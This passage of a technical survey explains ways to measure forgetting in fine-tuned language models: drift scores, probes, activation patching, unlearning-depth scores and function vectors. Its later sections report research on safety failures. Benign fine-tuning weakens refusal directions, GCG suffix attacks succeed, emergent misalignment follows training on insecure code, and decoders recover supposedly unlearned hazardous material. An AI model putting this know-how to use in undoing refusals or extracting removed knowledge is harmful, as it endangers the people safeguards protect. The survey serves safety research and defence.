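| N-gram memory | 26.4% | 0.97 | 0.63 | −0.012 | 68 |
| Shared LoRA | 97.3% | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.100 | 32 |
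| Merged LoRA | 64.4% | 0.79 | 0.13 | −0.087 | 94 |

Shared LoRA is a poor example of harmless drift, though, because the model solved fewer than half as many problems as before. The loss measures how well the model predicts someone else's solution, while solving a problem requires it to write its own. Many of the failures were also formatting problems, as the grading program couldn't find a final answer in 96 of the model's replies, compared with 56 for the original model.

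Merged LoRA, the better example, had a drift of 64%, yet its loss fell and it solved 23 more problems than the original model, again partly because more of its answers were readable. It changed the most of the three models by CKA, while shared LoRA changed the most by drift and cosine similarity. Someone relying on CKA alone would therefore have expected the worst results from merged LoRA, which performed best.

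The margin can also mislead if a correct answer doesn't depend on the chosen token. Before fine-tuning, the first token of the reference solution had the highest score in 10 of the 128 math problems. Under merged LoRA, another token scored higher in all 10. A correct solution can begin with many different words, so this doesn't show a loss of mathematical ability.

*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) reports another case of larger drift with less forgetting, in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With an extra training objective, hidden states drifted 1.3 to 3.6 times as far as in ordinary fine-tuning on school math, while the loss on general text stayed slightly lower. The differences in loss were only about 0.001, and each method was run only once, so this is weak evidence that the extra objective protects old abilities.

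### Where the drift appears and where it starts

Comparing hidden states layer by layer shows which layers changed, but those may not be where forgetting happens. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, an early study of image classifiers, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) used CKA to make this comparison. They trained networks on five classes of images and then on five others. During the second task, hidden states in the lower layers, near the input, barely changed, while those in the higher layers changed considerably.

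Besides measuring drift with CKA, the researchers reset some layers to their earlier weights after the second task. Resetting the highest layers restored much of the accuracy on the first task, more than resetting the same number of the lowest layers. This is stronger evidence than the drift itself, because it shows that undoing the change brings the ability back. However, they also found a training method that let the higher layers change by any amount without causing forgetting.

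Drift can be large in a layer that didn't cause it. In Wu's N-gram experiment, training changed no weights after the second layer, but drift on the math problems grew from 4% after layer 12 to 9% after layer 24 and 35% after layer 36. The later layers had amplified a small change from the earlier ones. This may be why Ramasesh and colleagues' result doesn't settle where forgetting starts in language models. Zheng and colleagues found that the disruption of old facts in these models seemed to start in the bottom layers.

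The layers that change most also aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for a task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. The hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers then estimated how much corrupting each connection between a model's components would lower its logit margins. The layers with the most important components were often not the ones that had changed most.

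Those estimates concern the task the model was learning, not the ones it was forgetting. But Li and colleagues also studied pairs of tasks and found that training on one damaged the other more when the two depended on more of the same components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of the loss. A small change in those components could therefore cause more forgetting than a large change elsewhere.

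### How strong the evidence is

The correlation of 0.85 comes from one training seed and one order of the languages. All seven tasks are of the same kind, so it's unclear whether the result applies to reasoning or general knowledge. The three methods received the same training data, but the N-gram memory had about 16 million trainable values per task and LoRA had 2.79 billion. The Llama experiment is only a partial replication because it used another kind of memory and trained merged LoRA on the full data but the other two methods on 1,024 examples per language.

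The 18 combinations aren't independent, either. The languages the model learned early went through more later training, which gave them more time to drift and to lose accuracy. Northern Sami and Navajo, the first two, drifted most under all three methods. It is fairer to compare the methods within a single language, where the amount of later training is the same. In Wu's figures, the order of the three methods by drift matches their order by added loss in three of the six languages. About one match would be expected by chance, so drift carries some information about added loss, but it is not a reliable way to choose between methods.

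Shenfeld and colleagues found a weaker relationship in a small image classifier. When they fitted curves to predict forgetting from various measures, the size of the change in hidden states explained 52% or 55% of the variation, depending on how they measured distance, while KL divergence on the new task explained 96%. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning led to different amounts of forgetting for the same amount of change in hidden states. This fits the margin identity, since two training methods can move hidden states equally far in directions that affect the old answers differently.

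### Choosing the inputs and the reference checkpoint

To check whether a model is forgetting Navajo, a researcher should measure drift on held-out Navajo questions in the format the model normally receives. The researcher can also measure drift on general text to check for damage to the original model. In Wu's experiment, the two sets of inputs would have led to opposite conclusions about the N-gram memory.

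Measuring drift at one token position per input may not be enough. With shared LoRA, the 97% drift on math was measured at the last token of the prompt, but drift was between 50% and 63% at four points within the reference solution.

The reference should be a checkpoint at which the model still had the ability. For an ability learned in pretraining, this can be the pretrained model. For a task learned later, it should be the checkpoint saved just after that task, because a comparison with the pretrained model mixes the changes from learning the task with those from forgetting it. When Wu compared the final models with the original one, the median margin of the first correct token had risen for every language under every method, even though the loss on each of the first six languages had gone up since the model learned it.

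Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it causes a different problem, because successive changes can cancel out. With the N-gram memory, drift on the math problems was 25% after the first language and 26% after the seventh. If the seven changes had been at right angles to one another, they would have added up to 69%. With shared LoRA, drift grew from 46% to 97%, with a temporary decline in the middle. Measuring every checkpoint against the same reference distinguishes a model that moves back and forth from one that keeps moving away.

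Hidden states can drift even when no ability is lost. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity, using names and other entities that were not in the training data. Drift was about 11% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% with self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier predictions. The paper attributes the 5% to learning the format of the new task and found no forgetting associated with it. If the vectors kept their lengths, that 5% corresponds to a relative drift of about 32%, which is more than merged LoRA's average on the languages it had partly forgotten. A threshold for concern therefore has to come from the same model, layer and type of input, ideally from a fine-tuning run known to have left the ability intact.

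## Testing with probes and patching what is still stored

Drift measurements show that hidden states have changed, but not whether they still contain the information an old ability depends on. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can test whether that information is still recoverable.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model fine-tuned on English can still tell French texts about law from French texts about medicine. The researcher runs several hundred labelled French texts through the model, saves one hidden state h per text at a chosen layer, and trains

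$$p = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

to predict the topic. Training changes only A and b, so the model itself stays as it was. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. If half of them are about law, guessing gives 50%, and a score of 95% means that the topic is easy to recover from that layer.

### Keeping the old probe or training a new one

After fine-tuning, the researcher can reuse the probe trained on the old checkpoint or train a new one on the new hidden states. Reusing the old probe tests whether the information is still in the same form. Training a new one tests whether it is there at all. Suppose fine-tuning rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees:

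| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Law, text 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Law, text 2 | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| Medicine, text 1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Medicine, text 2 | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

The old probe predicts "law" when the first number is positive. It gets all four texts right before the rotation but only two afterwards, which is no better than guessing. A new probe that uses the second number gets all four right.

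In a real model, the later layers and the output head depend on the form of the hidden states, much as the old probe does. If the old probe still works but the model's answers are wrong, the fault probably lies after the probed layer. If only a new probe works, the later layers may be getting the information in a form they can't use, although fine-tuning may have adapted them to it. If both probes fail, the information may be gone or stored in a way that a linear probe can't find.

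### Features that outlast the classifier

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, turned the new probe into a measure of forgetting:

$$F_{\text{probe}} = A^*_{\text{before}} - A^*_{\text{after}},$$

where A* is the test accuracy of a newly trained probe on the old task, before and after training on other tasks. They applied it to image classifiers, not language models. One network learned 100 classes of small photographs in ten tasks of ten classes each. Its accuracy on the first task was 82.2% at first and 20.8% at the end, but a new probe on the final network still scored 64.8%.

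Making the network four times as wide barely changed its final accuracy on the first task, which was 21.2%, but it changed probe accuracy to 70.5%.

In a shorter sequence of two tasks, Davari, Asadi and colleagues compared their probes with the CKA scores from Ramasesh and colleagues' study. CKA fell to 0.31 in the second-to-last block of layers and 0.22 in the last. New probes on those blocks lost only 1.1 and 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the network's own accuracy fell from about 85% to 64%. The hidden states had changed substantially but still held most of the information a classifier needed.

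Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a loss of probe accuracy deep forgetting and a loss of the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting. They credit Murata and others (2020) with an earlier measure that retrains all the layers after a chosen one. They also studied image classifiers, replaying some of the old images during later training. A small store of old images preserved most of the probe accuracy, but the network's own accuracy matched it only when the store held nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

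They attribute this to the few stored images clustering tightly around their class average. Many boundaries then separate the stored images perfectly, and the one that training happens to find often misclassifies the old images that were not stored.

One of their experiments resembles a language model in an important respect. A language model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in its hidden states, so they squeezed the features of a 100-class network through a layer of ten numbers. With 5% of the old images replayed, the gap was still there:

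| How the tasks arrive | Loss in the network's own accuracy | Loss in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New classes each time, one output head | 52.3 points | 26.2 points |
| Same labels each time, new images | 46.4 points | 35.1 points |
| New classes each time, a separate head per task | 18.5 points | 14.9 points |

The losses in the last column are too large to blame everything on the output head. Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory also predicts that features fade if no old data are replayed. Late in training, updates affect only the directions that the current classes use. What remains of an old class's average μ lies outside those directions, and weight decay shrinks it:

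$$\mu(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^{t-t_0}\,\mu(t_0).$$

With the learning rate η of 0.1 and decay coefficient λ of 0.0001 that they used for one network, about 37% of it would remain after 100,000 steps. This agrees with Luo, Lee and colleagues' finding that weight decay speeds up the loss of hidden abilities. But the formula applies only after the features have settled, and much of the forgetting may happen before then.

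### Comparing with a model that never learned the task

A probe accuracy of 64.8% sounds like memory, but a network that has learned to recognise cars and flowers may separate cats from dogs fairly well without having trained on either. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore measured what share of the gain from learning a task is later lost:

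$$F_{\text{relative}} = \frac{A_{\text{just after learning}} - A_{\text{later}}}{A_{\text{just after learning}} - A_{\text{just before learning}}}.$$

Suppose a network's own accuracy on a task rises from 20% to 85% when it learns the task, then falls to 22%. Probe accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, then falls to 71%. The network's own accuracy has dropped by 63 points and probe accuracy by only 14, but the first has lost 97% of its gain and the second 93%.

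Hess and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers trained on 19 tasks in a row. Except for the first few tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from each task. To check the early tasks as well, the researchers trained comparison networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Right after a task, probes on the network that had learned it scored 12 to 23 points higher than probes on the network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, this advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points for each of the first nine tasks, with standard errors of up to 1.5 points.

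Almost everything that the probes could still recover was available from the other tasks, which is a serious objection to using raw probe accuracy as evidence of memory. Lanzillotta and colleagues found something similar without replay. Soon after the network moved to a new task, the averages of the old classes had almost no component along the directions the network was using, just like those of classes it had not yet seen.

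Networks trained without a class also differ from one another, so one comparison model may not be enough. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained an image classifier ten times without one of its classes. On images of the missing class, another retrained network had an average CKA of 0.80 with these ten. A network made to forget the class with the SCRUB method also scored 0% on it, but its CKA with the ten was 0.52. This is well outside the usual variation, which shows that the network differs from one trained without the class but not that it still stores the class. The original network, which could still recognise the class, had a higher CKA of 0.58.

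If developers teach a task during fine-tuning, they can train a comparison model by repeating the same training sequence without that task. For an ability learned in pretraining, they would have to repeat pretraining.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can also score well because its training taught it the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For comparison, they gave each word the same random label everywhere it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

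| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one could have got much of its score by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). According to the survey of interpretability methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means one can't tell what the probe relied on, though the information may still be present.

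Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so the control tests only memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that other tests found most selective appeared least selective under the random-label control. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels using the hidden states, so a probe that must memorise a lot scores worse.

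A probe's control should preserve any shortcut in the data that the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

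In studies of forgetting, holding out whole categories is often simpler. To check whether a model still represents facts about people, a researcher can train a probe to tell true statements from false ones about some people and test it on statements about others. The probe can't have learned the facts about the second group from its own training. Luo, Lee and colleagues did this with grammar, training their probe only on kept rules and testing it on deleted ones. Using the same probe design and training examples at every checkpoint also helps, because whatever the probe can learn by itself then raises the scores at all of them.

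### When a linear probe misses the information

Suppose the hidden states for two texts about law are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for two texts about medicine are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A straight line can classify at most three of the four texts correctly, although the product of the two numbers is positive for law and negative for medicine. A probe with a hidden layer could separate the two topics.

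That extra flexibility also makes memorising easier. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%. But it also raised accuracy on the control from 82.4% to 93.0%, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model stores information in non-linear form. A better test is to train the same flexible probe on a model that never learned the material and see whether the probe does worse.

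### Decoders trained on the hidden states of unlearned models

Deliberate unlearning is a useful test case because researchers know what the model is supposed to have lost. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a decoder on the hidden states at each layer of unlearned models. The decoder starts as a copy of the output head and learns to predict the removed answers, one token at a time. They trained it on 80% of the removed material and tested it on the rest.

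| Benchmark | Material to remove | Model | Unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3 |
| MUSE-News | News articles and 100 questions about news | Llama 2 7B | 5 |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology | Zephyr-7B-beta | 4 |

On all three benchmarks, the decoders recovered material that no longer appeared in the models' ordinary outputs. On MUSE-News, the original model scored 56.3 out of 100 for reproducing articles word for word, and three of the five methods lowered this to 0.3 or less. Decoders still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. Just 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the removed material brought the three scores back to between 39.5 and 41.5.

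One method, RMU, had done well in earlier tests in which linear probes chose among multiple-choice answers, but Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders recovered considerably more. Their decoders are also linear, so the difference comes from the task, not from a non-linear probe. Disturbing the ranking of four options can ruin a multiple-choice score while leaving enough information to write out an answer.

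Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that outputs can hide information completely. Let W be the output head and v a direction in the last hidden state. If moving along v adds the same amount to every token's logit, the softmax cancels it. The sensitivity of the output to v is therefore

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\lvert (Wv)_i - \lambda\rvert.$$

For three tokens with Wv = (3, 3, 3), ε is zero, and a step of any length along v leaves the probabilities unchanged. With Wv = (3, 3, 4), ε is 0.5, and the third token becomes more likely. Let S be the sensitive fact, R the hidden state, Z the next token, C the text so far and μ_S the average position along v for each value of S. Under some assumptions about the noise, which has variance τ² along v,

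$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S).$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and N measures how spread out μ_S is. As ε goes to zero, the information the output carries about S through v also goes to zero, while the hidden state can still carry as much as before. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that any particular unlearning method does it.

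The experiments include no decoder trained on a model that never saw the material, so they don't show how much of the decoders' success came from what the models still stored. For Llama 2 7B, the decoder has about 131 million weights but was trained on only 80 news questions and tested on 20. On TOFU, splitting by question can also put different questions about the same author in both the training and test sets, so some of the recovered answers may come from clues in the decoder's own training. The relearning results do make it likely that much of the material was still stored.

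### Patching as a test of use

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, a model might represent whether a text is in capital letters, even though this doesn't affect its answers about law. Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses information by copying a hidden state from one run into another and running the later layers from there.

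Suppose an old model correctly gives an invented author's birthplace, but a fine-tuned version no longer does. A researcher runs both models on the same text and saves the fine-tuned model's hidden state at layer 10, at the token just before the answer. The researcher then reruns the old model with the saved state in place of its own at that layer and token, and checks the probability of the correct birthplace. If the probability stays high, the fine-tuned model's state still contains enough information for the old model's later layers to produce the answer.

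If the probability drops, the old model's own state there contained information that the fine-tuned state lacks, or has in a form that the later layers can't use. At an early layer, the drop may be small just because the old model can still get the birthplace from the hidden states of the other tokens, which the researcher hasn't replaced. So the experiment needs a baseline, and the natural one is a model that never learned about the author.

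Patching in the opposite direction, from the old model into the fine-tuned one, helps to locate a fault. If an old hidden state restores the answer, the fine-tuned model's later layers still work and the damage lies earlier. The test is informative only at layers well before the last one. When fine-tuning leaves the final normalisation and the output head unchanged, copying in the old model's last hidden state always restores the old model's prediction, wherever the damage is.

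### Measuring how deep the removal goes

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned patching into a score for unlearned models. They used TOFU and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with three kinds of model: a full model trained on all the authors, a retain model trained without the authors to be forgotten, and the unlearned model under test. They copied hidden states into the full model one layer at a time and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, where a drop of 0.7 roughly halves the probability.

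Let Δ_ret be the drop at a layer with states from the retain model and Δ_unl the drop with states from the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues keep the layers where Δ_ret is above 0.05 and compute

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_{\text{ret},\ell}\;\text{clip}(\Delta_{\text{unl},\ell}/\Delta_{\text{ret},\ell},\,0,\,1)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_{\text{ret},\ell}}.$$

Clipping keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. Suppose only two layers pass the threshold:

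| Layer | Drop with retain model's states | Drop with unlearned model's states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

The depth is (0.1 + 1.2)/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.65. A depth of 0 means the unlearned model's states work as well as the full model's own, and 1 means they work no better than those of a model that never saw the facts.

Lee and colleagues first checked the depth score on models whose training they knew. Models that had missed 10% of the facts scored 0.15, and those that had missed 50% scored 0.50. The team then compared 30 models that had trained on the facts with 30 that had not. For a random pair with one model from each group, the depth score ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the best measure based on outputs and only 64.8% for CKA.

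They also tested 150 unlearned models made with eight methods. One that had learned to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors had an average depth score of only 0.076. Its score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and every other type, so for most facts the training had changed little besides the final answer. One round of retraining on the removed facts restored many models' answers but changed their depth scores much less, as expected if the models had still stored the facts.

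A fixed readout can overstate how much of a fact is gone, as one example from Lee and colleagues shows. They applied the full model's output head directly to the hidden states of intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. By this measure, 80% of the fact was gone, but patching gave a depth of only 0.21. At layer 13, the logit lens gave 100% and patching gave 23%. The output head failed on hidden states whose form had changed, as the old probe did after a rotation, but the full model's later layers could still use them.

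Patching can also make information look erased when a new probe might still find it. This happens if the hidden states change so much that even the full model's later layers can't use them. Because the score is clipped, a model that has lost only the target facts and one that is damaged more broadly can both score 1.

### From deliberate unlearning to accidental forgetting

Both studies of unlearned language models confirm that a model can fail to give an answer that its hidden states still support. But the amounts they measured are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. Many unlearning methods train the model against specific answers, and the model can easily meet that objective by changing only the last steps of its computation. Fine-tuning on unrelated data doesn't target specific answers, and a long run may degrade the representations themselves. The TOFU facts were also taught by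 fine-tuning shortly before their removal, so they may be stored differently from facts learned in pretraining.

The patching method carries over best to tasks taught in sequence. In Wu's experiment with seven languages, for example, the checkpoint saved after Navajo could serve as the full model, and a run that skipped Navajo as the retain model. Pretrained abilities usually have no retain model. Lee and colleagues found that their 150 unlearned models ranked almost the same when they left out the retain model and averaged the drops over all layers, with a rank correlation of 0.994. A developer could therefore use patching to compare checkpoints, but without a retain model the size of the drop doesn't show what share of an ability is left.

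Someone checking for accidental forgetting also has to guess which abilities to test, whereas an unlearning benchmark comes with a list. Lee and colleagues' score depends on short answers whose exact words are known in advance, so it's unclear how well it would work for proofs or computer programs.

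## Tracking the features and directions tied to an ability

A drift score can show that hidden states have moved, but not whether the change affects translation, arithmetic or the refusal of harmful requests. To find out, researchers can locate the direction in the hidden states that drives a known ability and track it across checkpoints. If they don't know which ability may have changed, they can split the hidden states into thousands of features and compare them all across checkpoints.

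### Function vectors

A language model can often work out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it will usually answer "late". A function vector is a vector inside the model that represents a task like this one, giving a word's opposite. Adding the vector to the model's hidden states can make it do the task without any examples.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used these vectors to study forgetting. They extracted them with a method by Todd and others:

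1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of the task. For each attention head (one of the units that work in parallel in an attention block), average the output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task and the model usually gets it wrong.
3. In the shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
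4. Pick the ten heads with the largest average effect across several tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

For head k in layer l, the effect and the resulting function vector for task T are

$$\text{CE}_{lk} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\, h_{lk}\to\bar h_{lk}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled}), \qquad \theta_T = \sum_{(l,k)\in S}\bar h^{\,T}_{lk},$$

where S is the set of ten heads. If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "late" from 5% to 30%, that head's effect is 0.25.

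Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of five tasks. Some sequences contained only classification tasks, some only text-writing tasks, and some both. Writing tasks usually caused more forgetting. Llama 3 8B's average score on four general benchmarks fell by 10.7 points after one writing sequence and by 5.2 after a classification sequence.

After each task, they re-extracted the function vector for each benchmark and computed its cosine similarity to the original. On three benchmarks, including HellaSwag, scores tended to fall when the similarity fell. In one sequence, the similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in HellaSwag scores, but the sequence had only five tasks, so this figure is based on a handful of points. On the fourth benchmark, which involves counting objects, there was no apparent relation. Two cruder measures, the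 similarity of the last hidden states and the distance between the weights, followed the scores less closely.

Function vectors also gave some indication of the risk of forgetting before training. The model's score on a benchmark tended to drop more when the benchmark's function vector was less similar to that of the new task.

### Choosing the task and carrying it out

To test whether the vectors matter causally, Jiang and colleagues added a benchmark's original function vector to the hidden states of the fine-tuned model. This raised HellaSwag accuracy by 7.3 points on average, but they tried five layers and reported the best, which probably inflates the gain. In another test, they subtracted the newly learned task's vector, and HellaSwag accuracy rose from 39.5% to 49.1%.

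They interpret these results by splitting a prediction into two parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta.$$

Here P(θ|x) describes which task the model infers from the prompt, and P(y|x, θ) describes how it answers given that task. Jiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting mainly changes P(θ|x), so new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them. This is close to what Zheng and colleagues call a loss of task alignment.

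One of Jiang and colleagues' results fits less well. After a classification sequence, Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9% to 47.4% without examples in the prompt, and from 59.0% to 24.2% with five examples. The drop was larger with examples, even though they should make the task easier to identify. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had distorted the way the model infers a task from examples, which would be damage to a real and rather general ability.

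They also built a training method on this idea, which adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{LM}} + \alpha_1\sum_{(l,k)\in S}\lVert h^{\text{old}}_{lk}(x)-h_{lk}(x)\rVert^2 + \alpha_2\,\text{KL}\big[P(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{old}}^{+\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

The first penalty keeps the ten heads' outputs close to what they were before the current task. The second pulls the model's predictions towards those of the previous checkpoint with the new task's function vector added. The model can then learn the task using a function it already has. Both penalties use only new-task data.

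Training Llama 2 7B on a sequence of classification tasks without the penalties lowered its average general score, measured with examples in the prompt, from 54.4 to 27.7. With the penalties, the general score ended at 53.2, and the score on the trained tasks was slightly higher than without them. The function vectors for the general benchmarks also moved less. Combining the method with other protective techniques didn't always work well, and one combination lowered the score on the trained tasks by 8.8 points.

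### Refusal directions

The same approach works for conduct. To find a refusal direction, researchers average the hidden states of the last prompt token over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Earlier, Arditi and others found that adding this direction makes a chat model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

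In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), Du, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on a harmless mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. They then sent the models harmful requests, many of them disguised, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | With constraint | With constraint and safety examples |
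|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

A small amount of harmless data can do this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attacks succeeded more than 52% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with safety training.

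Du and colleagues extracted the refusal direction again at several checkpoints and compared it with the original. The direction turned most during the first of ten passes through the data. It changed a lot in the later layers of all three models, but in Qwen2 it changed most in the middle layers.

The constraint in the table penalises any change in z = r · x, the projection of a training example's hidden state onto the original refusal direction. Du and colleagues applied it strongly at first and then switched it off. With the constraint, the refusal direction drifted less and fewer attacks succeeded, while the models still learned to reason better. This is evidence that the drift contributes to the loss of refusals, but it isn't conclusive, because a penalty on hidden states at every layer may protect other things as well.

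Fine-tuning can weaken a refusal direction without rotating it, so measuring the angle alone can miss damage. Suppose the average hidden state is (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so the refusal direction is (4, 0). If fine-tuning moves only the harmful average, to (2, 1), the new direction is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is still 1, but the two averages are only a quarter as far apart as before. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes this weakening from a rotation of the refusal directions, and from a state in which harmful requests are so close to the boundary that a small disturbance prevents a refusal.

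The opposite mistake is also possible, because a direction can seem to have moved when the old one still works. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, studied a Llama 2 7B chat model that had been further trained on medical text. It still refused every plain harmful request in their test, but an automated attack called GCG, which searches for text to append to a request, succeeded 31% of the time. They strengthened a refusal direction r in one layer by changing its output weights:

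$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top W.$$

| Direction | Layer | GCG attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% |
| From the original model | Where the original model's direction was found | 20% |
| From the original model | Where the medical model's direction was found | 4% |
| From the medical model | Where the medical model's direction was found | 25% |

The best layer for finding the direction had changed, but the original direction still worked there, and it worked much better than the newly extracted one. Someone who only compared the two directions could have concluded that the medical model had lost the original. This comparison covers only one fine-tuned model, so it's unclear how often this happens.

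### Losing a habit and acquiring a new one

A safety score can fall because a model has forgotten a behaviour it learned in safety training, such as refusing harmful requests, or because it has acquired a new behaviour, such as giving malicious advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

Fine-tuning on code with security flaws can cause the second. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model this way, and it gave harmful or toxic replies to about 4.7% of test prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training data contain nothing about the topics of those replies.

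Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's hidden states for character traits such as flattery, can help detect changes from fine-tuning. To find one, average the hidden states for replies that show the trait and subtract the average for replies that don't. If ordinary requests project more strongly onto the vector after fine-tuning, this suggests that the model has gained the trait. A weaker projection onto the refusal direction for harmful requests suggests that it has lost the habit of refusing them.

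Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning may still rely on a direction the model already had. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and others in which fine-tuning on personality-specific data changed a model's behaviour through its existing persona vectors. It also cites Wang and others, who found features for a misaligned persona in models before fine-tuning, and found that training on harmful content amplified them.

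In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues suggest why this can happen unintentionally. A model has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If the direction for insecure code has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with one for malice, moving a hidden state by 1 along the first also moves it by 0.3 along the second.

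### Neurons shared by safety and mathematics

Training on mathematics can weaken refusals too. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. The share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points in four ordinary models and 3.6 in four that use only some of their weights for each token. When the researchers had the models only copy text from the same problems, the rate barely changed. The increase therefore seems to depend on the reasoning, not just on exposure to maths problems.

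To look for a cause, Yan and colleagues identified neurons (single numbers in the feed-forward blocks) important for refusing. They paired each harmful request with a lightly reworded version that the model was sure to refuse, then picked the neurons whose activation rose most with the rewording. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered maths accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random ones.

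This suggests that safety and mathematics depend on some of the same neurons. But neurons selected for large activations are probably generally more active than random ones, so silencing them might damage many abilities. A comparison with equally active neurons would be more convincing.

Yan and colleagues then measured how far fine-tuning shrank these neurons' activations on harmful requests (δ_safe) and increased them on maths problems (δ_math), and combined the two:

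$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}.$$

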